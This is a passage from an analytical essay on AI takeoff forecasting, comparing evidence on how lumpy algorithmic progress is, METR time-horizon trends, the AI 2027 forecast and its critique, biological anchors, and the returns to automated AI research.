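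Lumpiness affects how far one project can get ahead. If most progress comes from a few insights, the company that finds the next one could suddenly be years ahead of its rivals. A single discovery doesn't change the companies' ranking much when progress comes from thousands of small improvements, because every company finds some of them.

A Pareto distribution shows how large the difference can be. It is a standard model for quantities like wealth, where a few cases can be far larger than the rest, and its tail exponent $\alpha$ determines how rare the large cases are. If the sizes of advances follow this distribution, the largest fraction $p$ of them supplies

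$$\text{share of total progress} = p^{\,1 - 1/\alpha}$$

With an exponent of 1.16, the largest 1% of advances account for about 53% of all progress, and the largest 10% account for about 73%. With an exponent of 3, those shares fall to about 5% and 22%. The largest of a thousand advances would typically be about 290 times the size of the median one if the exponent is 1.16, but only about nine times if it is 3.

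Efficiency gains multiply, so the simplest way to compare their sizes is to count doublings. If one idea cuts the computing power needed by a factor of 8 and another by a factor of 2, together they cut it by a factor of 16, which is four doublings of efficiency. The larger idea supplied three of the four, or 75%.

### The 2024 estimate

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (*Algorithmic progress in language models*, 2024) analysed 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, using each model's size, the amount of text it was trained on and its loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next word. They fitted a formula in which loss falls as models and datasets grow, and each passing year has the same effect as a fixed percentage increase in both.

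"Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" found that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. At that rate, the computing power needed would have fallen about 22,000-fold from 2014 to 2023. The paper estimated that the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models, cut the computing power needed by a factor of 7.2. That is about 20% of the total gain, measured in doublings, so most of the progress seemed to come from other sources.

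This method is poorly suited to detecting large, sudden advances. The formula assumes steady progress, so it would fit a smooth curve even if progress came in steps. It also gives the transformer almost the same advantage at every scale. Ho and colleagues warned that some innovations may help large models much more than small ones. They also cautioned that no comparison in their data showed a gain close to 22,000-fold.

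### Looking for the gains by experiment

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find the 22,000-fold gain by experiment. They began with ablations on a small transformer with 3.6 million parameters. In each ablation, they replaced one modern component with an older one and measured how much more computing power the model then needed to reach the same loss.

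Most components made little difference. A newer activation function (the formula each artificial neuron applies to its input) saved a factor of 1.17, and a newer way of encoding word order saved a factor of 1.44. The choice of learning-rate schedule made a difference of less than 5%. The largest saving from a single component, a factor of 1.87, came from changing where the network rescales its internal signals.

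Even these figures overstate the total. Tested one at a time, four of the changes should together have saved a factor of 3.55, but when the researchers reversed all four at once, the difference was only a factor of 1.33. They compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might run worse than in a Model T because the other parts don't suit it. Testing changes one at a time can therefore make a long list of small improvements look more valuable than it is.

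They also compared the modern transformer with an LSTM (long short-term memory network), an older design that reads text one word at a time and carries a memory forward. At this small scale, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing power as the transformer. They then added published estimates for better datasets and other improvements they had not tested, which brought the total to about 76-fold and left a factor of 290 unexplained.

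They found most of the missing gain when they trained both designs at a range of sizes. Loss fell with computing power $C$ according to

$$L - L_{\min} = A\,C^{-a}$$

where $L_{\min}$ is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because text is never fully predictable. The exponent $a$ was 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.089 for a transformer like the original 2017 version. If we set the two losses equal, the transformer's advantage grows in proportion to

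$$C^{\,0.089/0.067 - 1} \approx C^{\,0.33}$$

Each tenfold increase in computing power therefore roughly doubles the advantage. On these fits, the advantage is about 6-fold at $10^{15}$ arithmetic operations and about 30-fold at $10^{17}$, and would be about 1,300-fold at $1.3 \times 10^{22}$, which they take as the 2023 frontier. Modernising the transformer's components hardly changed the exponent (0.093), so those improvements help about equally at every scale.

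Developers did not get the full 1,300-fold gain immediately, because until 2022 they followed a rule called Kaplan scaling, which made large models too big for the amount of text they were trained on. DeepMind corrected this with its Chinchilla model. Gundlach and colleagues therefore divide the gain at the 2023 frontier as follows.

| Source of the gain | Saving in computing power | Share of doublings |
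|---|---|---|
| Move from LSTMs to transformers | 352-fold | 72% |
| Better balance between model size and text | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| Improvements that help equally at every scale | 2.6-fold | 12% |
| Total | 3,360-fold | 100% |

For a small model trained with $10^{16}$ operations, the total gain might be only 20-fold. That is less than the 32-fold gain that Moore's law, the rule of thumb for progress in computer chips, would give over ten years.

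The two studies disagree about lumpiness almost exactly as the two Pareto exponents do. Gundlach and colleagues discuss roughly ten kinds of innovation, and they credit one of them with 72% of the doublings, close to the 73% that the top tenth supplies at an exponent of 1.16. Ho and colleagues credited the same innovation with 20%, close to the 22% at an exponent of 3. One reason for the difference is that the 2024 formula counts the transformer's growing advantage as steady yearly progress. (The match is only an illustration, since the number ten depends on what researchers chose to study.)

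The experimental result is also uncertain. Anson Ho, who worked on the 2024 estimate, objects in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* that the result extrapolates from tiny models across about five orders of magnitude. The total would be 485-fold if the true gap between the exponents were 25% smaller, and 35,860-fold if it were 25% larger. The first version of the paper by Gundlach and colleagues gave 6,930-fold. Few researchers have tried to scale up LSTMs, so better tuning might also narrow the gap. The transformer and the Chinchilla correction still account for most of the gain in every variation that Gundlach and colleagues tried.

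They may even have missed a large advance by counting mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of the network for each word, as a 2-fold gain at every scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites two studies that found the design's advantage grows with scale. One estimated a 7-fold gain at $10^{22}$ operations, and the other a 20-fold gain at $10^{20}$.

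### Why the yearly estimates differ

Epoch AI's review lists several other estimates from 2025, including one by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, one by Scher, and a new one by Ho and others. Patel and Han's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* added an experiment in September 2026. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict a huge body of text.

| Estimate | Yearly gain in efficiency | Method |
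|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | 1.57-fold | Training small models |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1-fold | Training small models and extrapolating |
| Ho and colleagues | 3-fold | Statistical fit to past models |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | 3-fold | Statistical fit to past models |
| Ho and others, 2025 | 6-, 10- or 20-fold | Three different methods |
| Scher | 16-fold (median), 20-fold (overall judgement) | Comparing models of similar ability |

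A 1.57-fold yearly gain compounds to 15-fold over six years, while a 20-fold yearly gain compounds to 64 million-fold. Some of this difference is noise, because developers rarely publish how much computing power they used, and estimates are therefore often based on only a few models. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with around a fifth of the training computation. Extrapolating from these two models alone would give a gain of more than 200 million-fold a year.

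The companies with the most computing power may also have the best methods, and a statistical fit cannot easily separate the effects of the two. Whitfill has argued that correcting for this could lower the 2024 study's estimated growth rate by as much as a factor of nine.

The estimates also measure different things. In *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*, Beren Millidge objects to calling everything that computing power does not explain "algorithmic progress", because much of it comes from better training data. Patel and Han tested this by combining a model design from each year between 2019 and 2025 with a public collection of text from each year. Better data reduced the computing power needed by a factor of 12.0 and better designs by a factor of 3.7, measured by scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks. The savings overlapped, so combining the newest data and design gave a reduction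 of only about 15-fold, less than the 44-fold expected from multiplying the two.

Better data should account for more of the progress in a study based on benchmark scores than in one based on loss on a fixed text. Some of that data can be the output of a large model, which lets a developer train a small model with little computing power. Most estimates leave out the computing power that went into the large model.

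Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed in 2025 that the gain from better algorithms was about 4-fold a year. Byrnes, in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, suspects that this counts some progress twice. If a company buys more chips, finds that they work together less efficiently and then fixes the problem, the fix may count as a better algorithm while the chips also count as more computing power. Byrnes credits improvements to the learning algorithm, other than the transformer and the Chinchilla correction, with a gain of perhaps 10-fold since 2018, or about 30% a year. He adds that he has never trained a language model, while Amodei has worked in the field for years.

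Finally, the measured rate of progress depends on which architecture is the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of increasingly large transformers that all use mixture of experts. Their efficiency grows by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but does not grow relative to ordinary transformers, assuming a constant 2-fold advantage over them. A single old insight and a growing budget can therefore produce a steady yearly gain without any new discoveries.

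Ho's own best guess is 10-fold a year once later stages of training are included, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 50-fold. These yearly figures don't show whether progress comes from a few large advances or many small ones. Studies that separate the sources of progress suggest one very large advance in architecture and a good deal of gradual work on data.

### Hanson's argument from citations

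In *Debating Yudkowsky*, Hanson cited research on innovation in general, which he says finds that most value comes from many small innovations. That research doesn't settle whether AI depends more on large insights than other fields do. Hanson argues indirectly that it does not, reasoning that if some fields depended on a few great papers and others on steady work, citations should be much more concentrated in some fields than in others.

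Citations seem to be about equally concentrated across fields. Radicchi, Fortunato and Castellano (2008), in *Universality of citation distributions*, divided each paper's citations by the average for its field and found that the distributions for all the fields they studied then followed the same curve. Using the typical spread reported in *Universality of Performance Indicators based on Citation and Reference Counts* (2011), the top 1% of papers would receive about 12% of all citations. If citations measured the size of an advance, research advances would be more concentrated than a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 3, but much less concentrated than one with an exponent of 1.16.

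*Universality of citation distributions revisited* (Waltman, van Eck and van Raan, 2011) repeated the test on a large scale and found that many fields have fairly similar citation distributions, but quite a few do not.

A more serious problem is that citations are a poor measure of how large an advance is. The paper that introduced Adam, a popular method for adjusting a network's parameters during training, and the paper that introduced the transformer each have well over 100,000 citations on Google Scholar. In experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, a close variant of Adam reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.67 compared with the older method. They estimated that the transformer reduced it by a factor of 352 at the 2023 frontier, which is more than eleven times as many doublings in efficiency. The Chinchilla paper has far fewer citations than the Adam paper, although its estimated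 saving was larger.

Citations mostly show how many researchers used or discussed a paper. Adam is useful for training almost any neural network, so a huge number of papers cite it. Researchers in every field also tend to cite papers that others already cite, and this alone could produce similar citation curves in fields with very different kinds of progress. In that case, AI's curve would be nearly as likely to resemble those of other fields if AI progress were unusually lumpy as if it were not, so the resemblance is weak evidence either way.

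### One large insight and a gradual gain

Supporters of Yudkowsky's view can point out that one architecture accounted for most of the measured doublings, and that years of adjustments to it added little. Hanson's supporters can answer that the gain depended on ever larger budgets, and that in Patel and Han's experiment data mattered more than model design.

Hanson's side can also object to how these studies divide the credit. Patel and Han think the main value of many changes to model design was that they made larger training runs possible. As networks grow, they become unstable and run out of memory. A change that prevents this may save almost no compute in a small experiment, yet the transformer could not have reached its full advantage without it. In that case, part of the 72% belongs to the many small supporting innovations that Hanson described.

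Some of the transformer's gain came suddenly. Forethought, using the first version of the paper by Gundlach and colleagues, puts the transformer's advantage at about 91-fold at the scale of its introduction in 2017. That is more than half of the doublings it eventually supplied. But the figure is extrapolated, and the baseline is a basic LSTM rather than the best systems of 2017. Ho and colleagues estimate a 7.2-fold advantage by comparing the transformers in their data with all the other designs. At a normal rate of 3-fold a year, the transformer was worth about two years of progress on the lower estimate and about four on the higher one. Either would be a real jump in level, though well below the ten years that AI Impacts calls substantial.

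The transformer did not put Google far ahead, because Google's researchers published the design and anyone could use it. OpenAI built its first GPT model on it within a year. The rest of the transformer's advantage appeared over years, only as developers paid for larger training runs, and competitors could pay for those too. A large insight need not cause a large jump if it is fairly weak at the scale where people first try it and everyone can adopt it at that stage.

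Byrnes reads the same history as weak support for a sudden takeoff. If the transformer's learning algorithm needed few later improvements, researchers must have nearly reached its best possible efficiency soon after they found it. He expects a different kind of AI to replace language models eventually, and on this evidence it would not need decades of refinement to work well. On his view, a shortage of small improvements can make the next large one more abrupt, so lumpiness and continuity are separate questions even within one technology.

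### What would make the next large insight different

The next insight may appear when far more computing power is available. Forethought points out that an improvement that would bring a 3-fold gain today might bring a 100-fold gain if someone discovers it later, when training runs are larger. If nobody had thought of the transformer until 2023, its first large training run could have brought a gain of several hundred-fold at once, equal to more than five years of progress at 3-fold a year.

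Suppose a new architecture improves on the transformer's exponent by the same proportion as the transformer improved on the LSTM's, but only breaks even with the transformer at $10^{20}$ operations. Below that scale it is worse, so a researcher with a small budget would probably abandon it. Its advantage would be about 2-fold at $10^{21}$ operations and about 90-fold at $10^{26}$, roughly the size of the largest runs today. A company that scaled up in tenfold steps would see the advantage roughly double each time and could predict the result, but outsiders would see only the finished model.

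A delay this long may be unlikely, because an insight becomes easier to notice as it becomes more valuable. Forethought argues that in 2026 even a badly built transformer would beat an LSTM so clearly that researchers could hardly miss the difference. With many companies running large experiments, somebody would probably find a new architecture while its advantage was still small. This argument is weaker if only a few companies can afford experiments at the scale where the advantage first shows.

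Secrecy would also help the company that found the insight, since leading companies no longer publish their most valuable methods the way Google did in 2017, though the most recent example suggests that secrecy may not protect a lead for long. With o1, OpenAI introduced training that teaches a model to reason at length before it answers. Epoch AI estimates in its review that early reasoning models brought a roughly 10-fold gain on some benchmarks. OpenAI did not publish the full method, but the Chinese company DeepSeek came close to o1's performance within months. A company could do much more with a few months' lead if the insight also sped up its own research.

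Byrnes also thinks the next kind of AI will need very little computing power and no large body of human text, so its inventor would not have to wait for a bigger budget or better data. We can't judge from the transformer's history whether such a method exists, because the transformer gained its advantage by making good use of both computing power and data.

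## Extending trends or modelling causes

A forecaster can extend a measured trend without knowing what drives it. If a quantity has doubled every year through several changes of design and management, its causes have evidently survived those changes. But the trend will continue only as long as its causes do. Processor clock speeds rose for decades, then stalled around 2005 because chips could no longer shed the extra heat. A forecaster could not have predicted the stall from a graph of past clock speeds.

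Someone who models the causes can sometimes predict such a change. An engineer who knew how heat increases with clock speed could have worked out roughly when clock speeds would stop rising. But a causal model needs a number for every cause, and in AI many of these numbers are guesses. Two people can put reasonable guesses into the same equations and get dates decades apart.

In 2008, Yudkowsky objected to Hanson's growth curves, arguing that AI systems that take over AI research would change the main cause of progress.

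### Forecasting tests outside AI

Researchers have tested trend extrapolation on other technologies by hindcasting, which means forecasting from the data available at some past date and comparing the forecast with what happened. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, did this for the costs of 62 technologies, from transistors to beer, with records of 10 to 39 years. They compared six formulas. One was a generalised Moore's law, a pure trend over time in which cost falls by a fixed percentage every year. Another was Wright's law, a very simple causal model in which cost falls by a fixed percentage whenever total past production doubles, on the theory that manufacturers learn by making things.

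Wright's law gave the best forecasts, but Moore's law was close behind. The differences between one technology and another were about ten times as large as the differences between the formulas. The near-tie has a simple explanation, which the economist Devendra Sahal had proposed decades earlier. Suppose cost falls as a power $w$ of total production, and total production grows exponentially at a rate $g$. Then

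$$\text{cost} \propto (\text{production})^{-w} \propto \left(e^{gt}\right)^{-w} = e^{-wg\,t}$$

which is Moore's law. Production did grow roughly exponentially in almost every case, so the two laws made nearly the same forecasts. They would separate only if production sped up or slowed down. A later study, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), found that when one law was badly wrong about a technology, the other was usually wrong in the same direction and by a similar amount.

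A formula that combined time and production fitted the past well but forecast so badly that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the comparison. When two causes grow together, their separate contributions can't be estimated reliably from the data, and the fitted shares are mostly noise. A causal model of AI built from a few years of data could have the same problem.

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, asked how wrong a trend forecast is likely to be. They made 6,391 hindcasts for 53 technologies, up to 20 years ahead, each using only the six most recent years of data. In the simplest version of their model, the typical error in the logarithm of the cost is

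$$\text{error} \approx K\sqrt{\tau + \frac{\tau^2}{m}}$$

where $K$ is the size of a typical yearly surprise, $\tau$ is how many years ahead the forecast looks and $m$ is the number of past yearly changes it uses. The first term arises because surprises accumulate, and the second because the forecaster has only an estimate of the true trend. The errors grew with time much as the formula predicts, though the squared errors were about twice as large, because good and bad years tend to come in runs. The records included some clear breaks in trend, but these were too small and rare to make forecasting useless.

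That result somewhat overstates how well trends predict. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not fallen significantly over the whole record, including nuclear electricity and crude oil. A forecaster would not have known in advance which ones to drop.

Trend-based forecasts have also done well against expert judgement. Savage, Davis and colleagues report in *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts* (2021) that reviews of past expert forecasts often find them inaccurate and seriously overconfident. In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (2021), Jing Meng and colleagues compared experts' cost forecasts for six energy technologies with forecasts from versions of Moore's and Wright's laws, checking both against actual costs in 2019. The models' ranges contained the true cost much more often than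 the experts' ranges did. The models' central estimates were also closer for five of the six technologies, according to *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a summary from the climate research centre CMCC.

However, both methods overestimated costs in five of the six cases. Meng and colleagues suspect that policy and market forces had changed the whole energy sector. If so, the trend failed because its causes had changed, and the six technologies were far from independent tests. The comparison covers at most ten years, and the researchers warn against concluding that models generally beat experts.

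### From technology costs to AI ability

Costs have natural units, such as dollars per watt. The closest equivalent in AI is the money or computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance, and these studies are a fair guide to that. Takeoff mostly concerns how high the best performance can go, which has no natural unit.

AI also improves unusually fast, which makes it harder to forecast. Farmer and Lafond found that yearly surprises are larger in technologies that improve faster. For solar panels, which became about 10% cheaper a year, $K$ was 0.15. A three-year forecast based on six past yearly changes would typically be wrong by a factor of 1.4. If the cost of some AI ability fell threefold every year, their fitted relationship would put $K$ at about 0.86. The central forecast would then be a 27-fold fall over three years, with a typical error of a factor of 6. A 4-fold or 160-fold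 fall would therefore not be very surprising. This extrapolates slightly beyond their data, in which the cost of DNA sequencing fell fastest.

Extending a trend in AI's programming ability may also help little in predicting its progress at negotiation. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* points out that wind turbines have followed Wright's law more slowly than transistors, and suggests that AI may likewise improve more slowly at some jobs than at others.

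### METR's time horizons

METR's time horizon is the closest thing to a natural unit for AI ability. For each AI model, METR fits a logistic curve of success against task length, mostly on software tasks. The model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Fitting a straight line to the logarithms of these horizons against release dates gives a doubling time.

The result depends heavily on where the trend line starts. METR's *Time horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling time for each of three starting points. The last two columns below extend each trend two years from Claude Opus 4.5, which was released in November 2025 and had a time horizon of 320 minutes.

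| Models included | Doubling time | Growth in two years | Horizon after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 13-fold | 70 hours |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 48-fold | 250 hours |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 290-fold | 1,600 hours |

These three horizons range from less than two working weeks to about nine months, and all come from the same measurements.

The measured trend also depends on the choice of tasks. When METR enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, while those of two early versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. People had been timed on only 5 of the 31 tasks expected to take eight hours or more, and the times for the rest were estimates. *How to game the METR plot* notes that only 14 tasks lay between one and four hours, the range that determined the leading models' scores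 during 2025. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting a statistical mistake lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and affected earlier models less.

None of this undermines the finding that time horizons have grown very quickly. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found horizons of 50 to 200 minutes in mathematics contests, science questions and programming, doubling every two to six months. But METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026), by a main author on the original research, says many people overstate the precision of the figures.

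The same note provides a small test of the trends. Horizons grew about sixfold in the nine months after METR published its original result. The published seven-month doubling time implied growth of only 2.4-fold, while the four-month doubling time that METR reported for the period since 2024 implied 4.8-fold. The recent trend predicted this growth better, but a recent trend is also the most likely to reflect something temporary.

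*METR time horizons now 10x/year* discusses two possible temporary causes of the faster growth. Developers have rapidly expanded reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives a reward for success. They have also let models use more computing power on each answer. If either explains the faster growth but cannot be expanded much further, the old seven-month doubling could return. Two years of doubling every 3.5 months would still leave horizons about ten times longer than the old trend implied. In the terms used for other technologies, that would be a jump of two years' progress at the old rate, caused by a temporary change of slope.

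### A steady doubling or a shrinking one

Some forecasters expect the length of tasks that AI can complete to double faster and faster. They argue that planning and correcting mistakes are general skills, so a system that can manage a project lasting several weeks has most of what it needs for one lasting several months. An AI that could do everything people do would have no upper limit on the length of tasks it could complete, and doubling at a steady rate would never reach that point.

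Suppose a model has a one-hour horizon today. On one curve, the horizon doubles every four months. On the other, the first doubling takes four months, but each later one is 10% shorter than the one before, so the second takes 3.6 months and the third 3.24.

| Months from now | Steady doubling | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4 hours | 4.4 hours |
| 12 | 8 hours | 10.5 hours |
| 16 | 16 hours | 29 hours |
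| 24 | 64 hours | 420 hours |
| 32 | 256 hours | 40,000 hours |

After eight months the curves differ by only 9%. METR's 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 ran from 170 to 729 minutes, so its upper end was 2.3 times the central estimate. The curves take about 18 months to differ by that factor, and by then the faster one is above 50 hours. Averaging over many models would reveal the difference somewhat sooner, but only if there were enough tasks of the right length. Benjamin Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the longest task in METR's collection took about 30 hours as of spring 2026, and METR has since said that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

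The historical data don't settle the matter either. GPT-2, released in February 2019, had a horizon of about two seconds, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released six years later, had one of about 50 minutes. If the curve with shrinking doubling times had just reached 50 minutes, and its next doubling would take four months, it would have passed two seconds 6.8 years earlier. That is fairly close to the actual six years, and much closer than the 3.5 years that a steady four-month doubling would have taken. But a steady seven-month doubling that sped up once, in 2024, fits at least as well, and it gives no reason to expect another speed-up.

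*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* uses a fuller statistical model to fit four curves to METR's data. One is a steady exponential, two accelerate and one levels off. All four predict success on the tasks about equally well. The curve that levels off almost never reaches a horizon of one month, while the others eventually pass every threshold. After a METR researcher pointed out that early AI models might rule out some of the curves, the author added those models to the data, and the fits were still almost equal.

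The argument from general skills is also open to doubt. A commenter on Todd's essay observes that getting good at projects lasting several weeks does not make a junior programmer able to guide a huge project for years. People seem to need new skills for longer work, and AI may too.

### AI 2027 and its successor

Shrinking doubling times were important to *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025. In it, AI companies automate their own research during 2027. One of the forecasts behind the scenario extended the trend in METR's horizons until it reached a "superhuman coder", an AI that does the work of a company's best programmers faster and more cheaply. The forecasters gave substantial weight to a curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. They also assumed that AI would speed up research along the way.

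In June 2025 a physicist who writes under the name titotal published *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. One of his main objections follows directly from the arithmetic. If the first doubling takes $T$ and each later one takes 10% less, the time needed for infinitely many doublings is

$$T\left(1 + 0.9 + 0.9^2 + \dots\right) = \frac{T}{1-0.9} = 10\,T$$

If the first doubling takes four months and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months. The starting horizon does not appear in the formula, so an AI that can do one second of work and an AI that can do one day of work reach an infinite horizon on the same date. Current ability therefore has little influence on the forecast, which depends mostly on the 10% figure. The forecasters offered a brief argument and hardly any data for that figure.

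Lifland accepted several of titotal's criticisms. He still defended the idea that AI's time horizons will double faster over time, since a steady doubling rate would imply that AI never quite reaches the unlimited horizon a person effectively has. That is a good argument that doubling times must shorten at some point, but it doesn't establish when or by how much.

The group, now called the AI Futures Project, replaced the forecast with a new model in December 2025. It models coding, the choice of experiments and the supply of computing power separately, and calculates how automating each would affect the next stage of research. It put the full automation of coding about three years later than the old model had, largely because it assumed that AI would speed up research less before that point. This change in one assumption moved the forecast by years, although there had been no comparable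 surprise in the measurements.

The new model still has the old difficulty, because it uses METR's trend to estimate when coding will be automated. METR's *Time horizon limitations* calls the model highly sensitive to how sharply horizon growth accelerates, a parameter on which there is little data. The horizon needed to automate coding is also uncertain. METR's tasks are self-contained, while most human projects that last for months involve working with other people, so nobody knows exactly what a horizon of several years would mean.

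### Biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting Transformative AI with Biological Anchors*, a draft report from 2020, relied more on modelling causes. Cotra treated computing power as the main obstacle. She estimated how much of it a developer would need to train an AI that would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did, and then estimated when somebody could afford it.

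The estimates of the computation needed came from biology. If a brain performs about $10^{15}$ operations a second, it has performed about $10^{24}$ by age 32. All the nervous systems in evolutionary history might have performed about $10^{41}$. Cotra spread her probabilities over these and several intermediate estimates, then added forecasts for chip prices, spending and better algorithms. Her median date was about 2050.

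In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works* (2021), Yudkowsky replied that people had tried this before. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that matching a human brain would take about ten trillion operations a second, and expected supercomputers to reach that speed by 2010. They passed it by 2002, but no human-level AI followed. Yudkowsky argued that the computing power an AI needs depends on how well people understand intelligence, and can't be worked out from the brain. He noted that a brain also runs on about 20 watts, but that nobody would forecast AGI for the year in which computers could draw that much power.

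Holden Karnofsky, who then helped to run Open Philanthropy, answered that the biological figures were more useful for setting rough bounds than for picking a year. That is a reasonable defence, although bounds that differ by a factor of $10^{17}$ leave much to judgement. Moravec's failure shows that computing power alone is not sufficient for AGI, but the later success of larger language models suggests that Cotra was right to give it a central role.

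Cotra's forecast depended heavily on her assumption about algorithms. She assumed that every two to three years, better algorithms would halve the computing power needed. Ho and colleagues later estimated a halving every eight months for language models. Over ten years, halving every two and a half years reduces the requirement 16-fold, while halving every eight months reduces it about 33,000-fold. In 2022, Cotra moved her median to about 2040. Yudkowsky had objected that nobody could know this kind of number beforehand, and in this case he was largely right.

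### Returns to AI research

The most important number in models of recursive self-improvement is the return to research effort. Let $A$ be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much useful work it gets from a given amount of computing power, and let $L$ be the amount of research effort. A common assumption in economics is that

$$\text{growth rate of } A = c\,L^{\lambda}A^{-\beta}$$

Here $\lambda$ is the return to research effort. If doubling the number of researchers less than doubles progress, $\lambda$ is below 1. The exponent $\beta$ is the rate at which ideas get harder to find as software improves, and $c$ is a constant.

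Now suppose that AI systems do all the research on a fixed supply of chips. Software that is twice as efficient lets a company run twice as many AI researchers, so $L$ grows in proportion to $A$, and the growth rate becomes proportional to

$$A^{\lambda-\beta}$$

If $\lambda$ exceeds $\beta$, each improvement more than offsets the greater difficulty of the next, and progress speeds up. If $\lambda$ is smaller, progress slows down even though AI does all the research. In the examples below, software starts out improving by one doubling a year.

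| Assumption | Gain after 2 years | Time to a 1,000-fold gain |
|---|---|---|
| $\lambda = 0.6$, $\beta = 0.5$ | 4.4-fold | 7.2 years |
| $\lambda = \beta$ | 4.0-fold | 10 years |
| $\lambda = 0.5$, $\beta = 0.6$ | 3.7-fold | 14.4 years |

By the time of the 1,000-fold gain, software is improving twice as fast as at the start in the first case and half as fast in the last. In the first case, the equation gives infinite efficiency after 14.4 years, so real progress would have to hit some physical limit before then.

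Researchers usually estimate the ratio $\lambda/\beta$, which is above 1 if progress speeds up. When a technology improves at a steady rate, the ratio equals the number of doublings in its performance divided by the number of doublings in research effort. Bloom, Jones and colleagues found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that keeping up Moore's law had come to take about 18 times as much research effort as in the early 1970s. That is about four doublings of effort for some twenty doublings of chip density, which gives a ratio of roughly 5.

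Estimates of the ratio for software vary widely. Epoch AI researchers found about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish, which has unusually good records, and about 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. In Forethought's *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025), Davidson and Houlden chose 1.2 as their best guess for AI, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6 that includes both slowing progress and sharp acceleration.

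A simple calculation reproduces the uncertainty. If AI software becomes three times as efficient every year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, and the number of researchers grows by half, the ratio is 2.7. The lowest estimate of yearly progress, 1.57-fold, gives 1.1, and the highest, 20-fold, gives 7.4. But researchers also need chips for their experiments. If research effort includes these chips and therefore grows fourfold a year, threefold progress gives a ratio of only 0.8.

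A shortage of chips could also hold back automated research if extra researchers cannot make up for it. Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure this with ten years of data from four AI companies. In one version of their model, researchers could easily replace computing power, which makes a fast software takeoff plausible. In another, which accounted for the growing amount of computing power needed for experiments on the largest AI models, researchers could hardly replace it at all, which makes such a takeoff very difficult.

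### Data that could separate the methods

The record of AI progress has the same weakness as the records of technology costs, because spending, computing power and the number of researchers have all grown roughly exponentially along with the results. A curve drawn against time therefore fits the past about as well as a curve drawn against any one of these causes, or a model that combines them. The methods make different predictions only when one cause starts to grow faster or slower, or when AI itself becomes a large part of the research effort.

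If progress continued at its old rate during a lasting slowdown in the growth of computing power, while research staff kept growing, the companies' total computing power could not have been the main driver of progress. Companies could find out sooner through experiments that give similar research teams different amounts of computing power or different access to AI assistants. These experiments would measure returns to effort directly, at least for the kind of research the teams do.

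Better records of forecasts would also help. Sarma and colleagues note that AGI forecasting has no collection of resolved forecasts for judging its methods, and that nobody has independently validated its most influential models. They recommend that AI companies track how much of their own research AI has automated, since this is the cause most likely to change. They also want tests that developers cannot see in advance, because leading benchmarks often become too easy within two years. In the example of the two horizon curves, the difference took 18 months to emerge, so a test with a two-year life would barely last long enough to show it.

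Even a well-measured model of this kind would not settle the whole dispute, because Yudkowsky expects the decisive change to be one that no current measurement tracks. A forecaster who wants to include that possibility has no curve to extend or parameter to estimate, and has to rely on something like how often other technologies have made sudden jumps.

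## Evidence from current systems: whether they lead to AGI

Benchmark trends and time horizons describe today's AI systems, most of which are built around a large language model. These trends are a good guide to takeoff only if AGI comes from roughly this kind of system, which many researchers doubt. Their doubts do not settle whether progress will be gradual or sudden, because people who share them disagree about that, and so do people who expect current methods to lead to AGI.

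| | Continuous progress | Sudden break |
|---|---|---|
| Current methods are enough | Dario Amodei; Google DeepMind's safety plan | No clear example; the *AI 2027* forecasters come closest |
| AGI needs something new | Yann LeCun; Dwarkesh Patel | Steven Byrnes |

Amodei still relies on his 2017 view of scaling, and he thinks progress has stayed within a year or two of the pace he expected. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, which mostly paraphrases the interview, reports that he gives a 90% chance of a "country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years. *AI 2027* predicts that language models will lead to superintelligence within months of automating AI research. But each system in its scenario improves on a slightly weaker one, so on a strict definition the forecast belongs in the first column.

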